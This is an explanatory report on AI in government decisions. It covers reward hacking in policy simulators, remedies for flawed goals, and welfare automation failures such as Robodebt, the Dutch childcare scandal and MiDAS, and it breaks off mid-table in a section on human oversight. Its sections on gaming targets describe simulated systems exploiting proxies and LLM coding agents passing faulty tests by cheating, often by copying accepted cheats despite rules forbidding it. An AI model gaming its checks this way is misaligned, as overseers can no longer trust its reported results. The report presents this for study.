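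In four of the five harmful cases, the damage came suddenly. In the clearest example, a computer-controlled car had to merge onto a motorway from a slip road. The system's goal was a high average speed, which normally goes with short journeys. Small networks merged the car and slowed the others a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. The average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

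A government that tested a small version of such a system would have seen nothing wrong. Checking that the target usually agreed with the real aim would not have helped much either, because the two remained strongly correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much each policy's choices differed from those of a smaller network they trusted. Each detector they reported did little better than guessing on at least one task.

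### How one omitted cost changes the winner

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a missing cost can change which lockdown looks best. Lower numbers are better.

| Policy | Health cost | Economic cost | Political cost | Total without politics | Total with politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then lock down hard | 50 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Lock down hard before people fall ill | 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
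| Tighten gradually from the start | 35 | 30 | 20 | 65 | 85 |

If the goal leaves out politics, the early, hard lockdown easily ranks first. It falls to last place, and the gradual policy ranks first, once the goal includes the political downsides. A better search wouldn't correct the first result, because the early lockdown is the best policy for the goal the system was given.

The result also depends on how much politics should count. If each point of political harm matters less than about 0.4 of a point of health harm, the early lockdown is best again. Someone has to decide how many extra illnesses to accept to avoid a riot, because the simulator can't determine that.

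### A hacked goal or a policy people overlooked?

In the pandemic experiment, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness could cause public unrest.

An epidemiologist might see it as a success. Acting before hospitals fill up is standard advice in an epidemic, but politicians often wait too long because voters can't yet see the danger. On this view, the system found a policy that protected both health and the economy, and the smaller network's policy was worse in every way except popularity.

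Which reading is right depends partly on why the policy is unpopular. If people dislike it at first but would approve once they saw the results, leaving political consequences out of the goal may have improved it. If people would stop obeying, the policy would fail even at protecting health. The original simulator can't show which would happen, because it gives each person a parameter for how likely they are to break the rules but doesn't model people becoming less obedient as they grow angrier.

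*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a later system, trained on a goal with the same omission, that kept strict restrictions in place even when few people were infected. This is a worse result, and few epidemiologists would defend such a policy for long. The same flawed goal can produce a brief early lockdown or a long unnecessary one, so officials would need to examine the policy itself as well as its score.

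### Staying close to a trusted policy

One remedy is to let the system improve on what people already do but penalise it for moving too far away. Laidlaw and colleagues have it maximise:

score on the proxy − λ × distance from the trusted policy

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and should be larger when the proxy is less reliable. In their theory, λ is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the real goal. This factor is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5.

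In the insulin simulation, a system with the goal of saving money gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the trusted policy, but over many steps the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the two policies by comparing the situations they lead to, as well as the actions they take.

They tested this on the pandemic simulator, again with political cost missing from the goal. Higher scores, closer to zero, are better:

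| How the researchers produced the policy | Score on the true goal |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −12.26 |
| Incomplete goal, no penalty | −29.57 |
| Incomplete goal, best version of the penalty | −10.24 |
| True goal | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented the disaster but achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over the trusted policy. Even this may be optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that did best on the true goal, and a government that could measure the true goal well enough to find that strength wouldn't need a proxy.

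Penalizing plans that differ from current practice also makes it harder to find solutions that people have missed. A plan that no government has tried will usually be very different from what governments do now, so the penalty will tend to rule it out, whether it is good or bad. The penalty is therefore a sensible safeguard for a system that runs a hospital's supply orders, but a poor one for a system that searches for new ideas.

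### Repairing the goal

Another approach keeps the flawed goal and corrects it with human feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the following method in 2025:

1. Train a system on the goal that people wrote.
2. Show people what it does next to what a reference policy does, and ask which they prefer.
3. Learn a correction from their answers and add it to the goal.
4. Train the system again and repeat.

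The method changes the goal as little as possible. It tries to leave the scores of two outcomes unchanged if the goal already ranks them as people do. If the goal ranks them in the wrong order, the method mostly lowers the score of the worse outcome, because designers more often reward something bad by accident than forget to reward something good.

The repaired goal produced a better policy than the reference policy in all four test environments, including the pandemic. It also did at least as well as the alternatives in each, often with far fewer comparisons. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences from the true goal, with some random errors, instead of collecting them from people. Real officials would have to compare two versions of a pandemic lasting about six months, and they might disagree with one another or change their minds. The researchers also found that in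 the insulin simulation, even the repaired goal led to worse results if training went on long enough.

A modern LLM can write a poor goal even from a clear, detailed description. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this with Google's Gemini 3 in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Their description of the true goal was based on its exact formula and was probably more detailed than a real official could write. For one version of the insulin task, the ranking of outcomes under the model's goal matched the ranking under the true goal only weakly, with a score of 0.21, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. When the researchers instead had the model compare pairs of imagined outcomes and inferred the goal from its choices, the score rose to 0.84. LLMs, like people, may be better at judging results than at writing formulas.

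### Leaving the choice open

A system can also keep the aims separate, present a Pareto front of the best trade-offs, as the land-use search did, and let a person choose. All three lockdowns in the example above belong on the front, because each is either best on one aim or a compromise between them. A minister who sees all three can weigh the political consequences without first putting a number on them.

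But a front shows only the aims that somebody thought to include. The first land-use front left out food. Adding every possible aim doesn't solve the problem, because with 20 aims almost every plan is best at something and the front rules out very little.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes a more fundamental change, which is to build machines without a fixed goal. Such a machine starts out unsure of what people want and learns from what they say and do. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let people stop it, whereas a machine that was certain of its goal would gain nothing by asking. Suppose the machine thinks a plan has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it simply acts, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it first lets a person block the plan, and the person blocks only bad plans, the expected benefit is 0.7 ×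 10 = 7.

The calculation assumes that people can recognise a bad plan. Russell acknowledges other difficulties too. People often act against their own interests, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Their wishes also change, and a machine could learn to change them so that they are easier to satisfy. When a decision affects millions of people who want different things, the machine needs some way to combine their wishes.

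### Do today's LLMs still game their targets?

LLMs can usually infer what a person means from an incomplete request, so one asked to lower carbon dioxide levels will not normally suggest killing everyone. This makes the machine in Russell's example, which takes its goal literally, less plausible than when he described it. But a system that can infer what people want may still pursue the measure instead.

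Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a problem that they couldn't solve as written. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote a program that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

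| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that work which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The agents cheated even though they had been given the rule. In their written reasoning, they often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted earlier. The sentence about acceptance is especially relevant to government because it only specified which measure counted. A ministry gives a system the same information whenever it explains how it will judge the results.

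Models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so these results don't show that one company has solved the problem.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see one cheater and no sign that the system had accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. This suggests that a government using many agents should check work before other agents can see it.

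All of these tasks involved programming, with a faulty test that could not be passed honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent that divides a health budget would face a less obvious choice between acting honestly and meeting its target. It might also be harder to catch, because a plan that moves midwives to the districts with the best record-keeping could pass for good management, while a program that returns a fixed wrong answer looks suspicious to anyone who reads it.

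### When people disagree about the goal

Most of the remedies so far assume that there is a true goal which the written one fails to capture, but people sometimes disagree about what the true goal is. In the insulin simulations, for example, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's medical risk as the flawed proxy and the cost of treatment as the true goal, because they had in mind a patient who struggles to pay. Laidlaw and colleagues instead treated cost as the proxy and the patient's health as the true goal. A policy that one team would call reward hacking could therefore be roughly what the other team wanted.

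In climate policy, the largest disagreement of this kind is about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits count for less than present ones. The present value of damage is:

present value = damage / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the damage occurs. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review used a rate of about 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on climate change, has used about 4.3%. For a million dollars of damage in 100 years:

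| Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249,000 |
| 4.3% | $14,800 |

Suppose a sea wall would cost $100,000 today and prevent exactly this damage. It would be a bargain at Stern's discount rate but a waste of money at Nordhaus's. An AI system could do the calculation perfectly with either rate, yet it would recommend opposite policies depending on which one it used.

Economists often break the rate down as follows:

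r = δ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth in what people consume, δ is how much less a person's well-being counts just because it comes later, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern thought it wrong to value people less because they will be born later, so he set δ at only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With η at 1 and g at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus wanted the rate to match the returns people actually earn on their investments, since money spent on a sea wall could otherwise earn those returns.

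Better forecasts could narrow the disagreement about g. AI might also expose mistakes in either side's reasoning, or work out what each rate would imply in other cases, such as pensions. But data cannot show how much a child born in 2100 should count. If a system reports only that the sea wall is worth building, it has adopted one side's answer to that question without disclosing it.

### Letting people set the goal

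If people disagree about a goal, one option is to have an AI system find out what they would choose. Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four people played a game in which each could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. In most groups, one player started each round with more coins than the others.

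Suppose, to simplify, that one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, and another has 2 and puts in both. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. If the rule pays players according to the amount they put in, the richer player gets 8 coins and the poorer one 3.2. If it pays them according to the share of their own coins they put in, the richer player gets 3.7 and the poorer one 7.5.

Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes, using simulated players who imitated how real people had played and voted. The resulting rule mostly rewarded players for the share of their coins they gave, and returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. When new people tried it alongside standard rules, such as equal division, a majority preferred the AI's rule each time. The rule also beat human referees who were paid to win votes.

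This result is attractive because the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what was fair. But in the unequal groups three of the four players were poorer, so a rule could win by favouring them at the expense of the fourth. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could oppress a minority, and present the method as a way to do research rather than to govern. Votes are also a proxy, since people voting minutes after a game played for small sums may choose differently from people who have lived under a tax system for ten years.

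*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, also at DeepMind, describes an approach based on discussion. Its system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair public discussion can lead reasonable people towards agreement. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. An LLM drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the statement predicted to rank highest overall, and the system revises it.

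More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

The 56% is a modest lead over mediators who were ordinary participants, not professionals. The members never spoke to one another, so they missed whatever people gain from having to answer someone directly. The machine doesn't check facts, and a group can agree on a false claim. The system picks statements it predicts people will endorse, so it may favour vague ones. "We should protect future generations at a reasonable cost" might satisfy both Stern and Nordhaus, but a ministry couldn't use it to decide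 whether to build the sea wall. The people the wall would protect in 100 years can't join the discussion.

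## What happened when governments let automated systems decide on welfare?

Welfare offices make millions of similar decisions about who qualifies for help and who has received too much, so governments have often handed this work to software. Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan all used automated systems in the 2010s to look for people who had claimed too much. Each government harmed more than 40,000 people, most of whom had done nothing dishonest.

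### Robodebt in Australia

Australia calculates income support by the fortnight, so someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help at that time. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used a system later known as Robodebt to search for past overpayments. It took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared this average with what each person had declared. If the average was too high for the support the person had received, and they didn't successfully explain the difference, the system recorded a debt.

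Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and correctly claims benefits in the second half. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
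| Benefit received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None claimed | A$175 |

The person owes nothing but seems to have received A$425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, which makes an apparent debt of A$5,525. The government often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to about A$6,080.

Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year, and they are the least likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

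A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, investigated Robodebt, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new system was meant to need almost no staff. Its designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

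Many people never made contact, since some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. In pilots, only about 40% made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

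Two lawsuits led the government to stop using averaged income to calculate debts. In the first, it recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. But it also asked its most senior legal adviser about the method, and he replied in September 2019 that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government then conceded the second case and stopped averaging.

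The Australian government promised to refund the money it had collected under robodebt and cancel the remaining debts, and agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. Evidence from the royal commission led the victims to appeal, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that some individually assessed payments won't start until mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The refunds, both settlements, and legal and administrative costs come to only about A$1.4 billion, so that figure seems to include cancelled debts.

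### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005. Before the allowance began, the government's legal advisers recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the rules in cases of extreme hardship. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the tax office to work like a machine.

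The tax office stepped up its checks in 2013, after a Bulgarian gang used fake addresses to claim other benefits. A computer model trained on past correct and incorrect applications picked out suspicious ones. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. DutchNews (2021) reported that Amnesty International found that people without it received higher risk scores. The Dutch data protection authority judged this use of nationality discriminatory.

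The model only chose whom to check. Officials then examined the paperwork by hand and could have excused small mistakes, but they usually applied an "all or nothing" rule. If a parent received €9,000 towards childcare but paid only €800 of her own €1,000 share, the tax office could demand the whole €9,000 back, although the money had gone to the childcare provider. A missing signature could have the same result. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, so she would have to pay €375 a month for two years or risk losing her car or home.

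Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider. They assumed that about 80% of such parents were in the wrong and accepted the risk to the other 20%, but no data supported these figures. Since many of these cases began with an investigation of the provider, it's unclear how much of the harm the model caused.

The "all or nothing" rule took shape around 2009 and lasted until October 2019, when the Netherlands' highest administrative court stopped supporting it. The whole government resigned in January 2021 (DutchNews, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021). Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

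Just over 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and the Dutch government finished assessing them at the end of 2025. By then it had paid more than €1.7 billion, according to an answer to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). Recognised victims received at least €30,000 and about €40,400 on average, which implies there were roughly 42,000 of them. About 60% received exactly the minimum. A flat minimum spares parents from proving every loss but also pays some of them more than they lost. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the junior minister had to respond to press reports of such overpayments.

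A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts, and warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow". In May 2026 the state commission against discrimination recommended halting data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards were in place, NL Times reported.

### MiDAS in Michigan

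Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. A federal appeals court described how it worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. People had ten days to respond, and if they didn't, the system automatically found them guilty of fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had found work.

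MiDAS also made nearly the same mistake as Robodebt. It spread a person's earnings over the three-month period for which employers reported wages. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and was then laid off would appear to earn $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including seven weeks on benefits. A finding of fraud cost much more in Michigan than in Australia, because the state added a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits and charged 12% interest. The state could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

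The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from those two years:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings of fraud were false. The error rate was far lower when staff were involved, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even then it was 44%, which is still appalling for an accusation of fraud.

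Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015, a few months after a trade union and a legal charity sued. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a separate lawsuit. State law now forbids the agency to find fraud solely because a computer has found a mismatch. An employee must examine the facts first.

### Jordan and Telangana

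In poorer countries, a wrong refusal can leave a family without food. Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helped to fund, gives monthly cash to poor families. It first excludes some families by fixed rules, such as owning a car less than five years old. It then ranks the rest with a formula of 57 indicators, including how much water and electricity they use. Like Novissi in Togo, it estimates poverty from indirect signs.

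For *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people in Jordan and found that these signs could mislead. A poor family may use a lot of electricity because its appliances are old. A poor family in a remote village may need a car to fetch water, even if it can hardly afford the fuel. The formula also undercounted some families because it left out non-citizens, and Jordanian women can't pass their citizenship to their children. The interviews can't show how many families Takaful wrongly refused. Togo's experience suggests that choosing by district or occupation would also miss many poor people, but a local official who visits a house can see why its electricity bill is high.

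The Indian state of Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika to check who was entitled to subsidised food. It combines records from many government databases and tries to match those that belong to the same person, which is difficult where many people have similar names and addresses. Al Jazeera's investigation *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that Bismillah Bee's family lost its food card because the system confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with Syed Hyder Ali and recorded him as a car owner.

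Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. The system wasn't responsible for all of these, since officials only began using it in 2016. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in person, and about 492,000 families asked for a review. Of the first 205,734 families reviewed, the state found that 15,471, or 7.5%, were eligible. At that rate, about 37,000 of the families that asked for a review would have lost their food cards wrongly. This error rate is much lower than Michigan's 85%, but the families affected lost access to cheap rice for years.

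### What the failures have in common

In all five systems, people had to disprove claims that officials hadn't properly established. In Australia, the department sent letters asking about wages from up to five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. Michigan treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Bismillah Bee's family had to prove that it didn't own a car.

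Savings targets made the problem worse. Australian officials told the cabinet that 866,857 reviews would save A$1.1 billion, before anyone had established how many of the people under review owed money. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. In Michigan, the fund that received the penalties grew from a few million dollars to many tens of millions. Savings are a proxy for accurate payments, and a false debt counts toward the target as much as a real one until a court orders a refund.

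Appeals existed in all three rich countries but did little for anyone except the person who appealed. Members of an Australian tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging a person's income couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected the cases of people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. The debt notices didn't explain the sums, so few people knew what they could appeal against. Dutch parents could go to court, but for about a decade the judges sided with the tax office.

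Automation also made each mistake affect more people. A caseworker who misunderstands how to treat irregular wages harms the people whose files she handles, and a colleague may notice. Robodebt applied the same misunderstanding to everyone. At its peak it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases officials had previously reviewed in a year.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

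After the childcare scandal, Amsterdam's welfare department wanted to show that a risk model could be fair. Its Smart Check system estimated which welfare applications probably contained errors and should be investigated. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city avoided many of the earlier mistakes. The model used only 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender. Its designers chose a type of model that could show how much each fact contributed to the score. They also consulted outside experts and a council that represented welfare recipients, most of whom opposed the idea.

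The first version was still biased. Among applicants whose applications had nothing wrong with them, it flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented this, because other facts about a person can be associated with nationality. After the designers changed the weights of the examples the model learned from, the difference nearly disappeared in tests.

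In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with problems. The city ended the project after spending about half a million euros.

Amsterdam's experiment failed but did little harm, because the city had decided beforehand what to measure, compared the system with its own staff and stopped when the results were bad. Australia also ran a pilot, but launched Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating the results.

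### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics think that Amsterdam's problems were to be expected. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, who include Arvind Narayanan, criticise systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and then decide how to treat the person on that basis. They studied eight prominent uses, such as predicting which defendants will commit another crime and which children are at risk of abuse, and argue that the same seven problems tend to affect them all:

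| Objection | How it could apply to welfare |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Knowing who will make mistakes doesn't tell officials whether to punish them or simplify the form |
| The thing that matters is hard to measure | The model learns which errors investigators found, and misses the fraud they overlooked |
| The people it judges differ from those it learned from | New applicants may be younger or have different jobs |
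| Individual lives are hard to predict | A sudden illness or job loss may not show up in any database |
| Adjusting the model can't remove unfairness between groups | Amsterdam corrected one bias and got another |
| People can't properly contest a decision | Nobody can prove that they won't commit fraud next year |
| People change their behaviour in response | Claimants learn which answers lead to a check |

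The fourth objection has good experimental support. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers received thousands of facts about American families and tried to predict outcomes such as a child's grades or whether the family would be evicted. The best models were only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts.

*Against Predictive Optimization* argues that these problems undermine the reasons for using such systems. Governments buy them because they expect them to be accurate, fair and cheap. But if the predictions are poor, accuracy is a weak reason to use them, and giving every person a serious chance to contest the result removes much of the saving. Wang and colleagues therefore want to require developers to show that a system is legitimate before anyone uses it, rather than leave critics to prove harm afterwards.

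The argument is persuasive for decisions that punish people but weaker for decisions to offer help, because a family that gets an unnecessary visit from a debt adviser loses little. Officials also make predictions when they don't have a model. If a city can investigate only 500 of 5,000 applications, somebody must choose the 500, and a caseworker who chooses on a hunch is also predicting. A lottery would avoid prediction but would usually find fewer errors.

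### How much of this was the machine's fault?

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that most of these systems weren't advanced AI. Robodebt used fixed rules. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had considered using AI and consulted the national science agency, which warned that the data might not be good enough. MiDAS also relied largely on fixed rules. Neither system tried to predict anyone's future, so the case against predictive optimisation doesn't directly apply to them. It fits Smart Check and the Dutch risk model better.

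People also chose these designs, and some hid the problems. Government lawyers in Australia warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to the cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no change in the law was necessary. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials while they were preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the ombudsman in 2017 (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). The commission didn't refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

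Caseworkers can be cruel and biased even without automated systems. Dutch officials applied the "all or nothing" rule by hand, and in Amsterdam the caseworkers were no better than the model at finding problems. Software can at least treat identical cases the same way. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists greater accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits. Most automated benefit payments cause no scandal, and people who qualify are better off when the money arrives in a day instead of a month.

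But the software also contributed to the harm. Before Robodebt, an official had to spend time on each review, so the department had to concentrate on cases where a large debt was likely. Once a review took almost no staff time, the government could pursue hundreds of thousands of people on weak evidence and leave them to establish the facts.

### Do the lessons apply to more capable AI?

A leading LLM of late 2026 would probably avoid some of these errors. It could read payslips, detect that a student had worked only in the summer, and explain a debt in plain language. It might also have distinguished Syed Ali from Syed Hyder Ali. Claimants could also use AI to understand a decision and write an appeal.

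A more capable system would still have left some of the causes in place. Australian officials already knew in 2014 that averaging could give the wrong answer, so they didn't need a better system to find that out. No model can recover a payslip that an employer has destroyed. If a government gives a capable system a savings target and treats people who don't respond as guilty, the system may become better at finding people who won't respond.

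Mistakes may also become harder to expose. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show that Robodebt was wrong. An AI system that weighs hundreds of facts could refuse a claim and give a fluent explanation that isn't the real reason. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts and consider a body to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules works well for a formula, but an expert can't tell from the numbers inside a neural network why it refused a particular family. Auditors would need to test how such a system treats many different cases.

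Terry Carney, a legal scholar whose criticism of averaging influenced one of the tribunal's rulings, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later Australian reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build harmful systems. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes a new Australian assessment program whose results staff can't change, and says that the disability insurance agency wants a similar one to calculate people's support. Even someone who wins a review only gets another assessment, after which the program decides again.

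## Can people catch bad AI advice, and what helps them do it?

After a scandal like Robodebt, governments usually promise that a person will check a computer's output before it affects the public. This helps only if that person can tell good advice from bad.

### What oversight rules assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the machine's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials can overrule the system, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too heavily.

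Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having an employee sign off on them. Letting people overrule the system does little good if they overrule it in the wrong cases. American judges often rejected algorithms' advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, believing its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Explanations don't reliably help either, since in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more.

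Government staff will probably struggle to catch bad AI advice. Governments often buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

Green also objects that oversight shifts the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it.

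Other evidence is more encouraging, though not enough for a government to assume that human review will remove errors. Green mentions a child-protection office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff were involved.

### Too much trust and too little

People do not always show automation bias. In three experiments in the Netherlands, political scientists showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

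The second experiment found a different problem, called selective adherence. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether a person or a machine had made the prediction. An overseer with this bias would regularly overrule the machine and look independent, while letting through errors that matched the prejudice. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern, but it took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

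Doctors have shown stronger signs of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from an LLM. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who got sound advice, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, clinicians more often ignored good advice than followed bad advice, so a general warning to trust AI less would have harmed patients there, even though it would have helped the doctors in Pakistan.

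### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The results are in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

Overall, people with AI did better than people alone, with a fairly large effect size of 0.64, but they did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

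One pair of experiments shows the difference clearly, because the design and the accuracy of the AI were the same in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Someone who can't spot fake reviews, for example, can't tell when the AI has labelled a review wrongly.

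The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. An official may therefore get more from AI when drafting a plan than when deciding whether to approve one.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a better system is harder to oversee. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, c the share of its mistakes that the overseer corrects, and w the share of its good advice that the overseer wrongly replaces. Then:

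accuracy together = p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × c

Suppose the overseer corrects 40% of mistakes and spoils 5% of good advice.

| AI alone | AI with this overseer |
|---|---|
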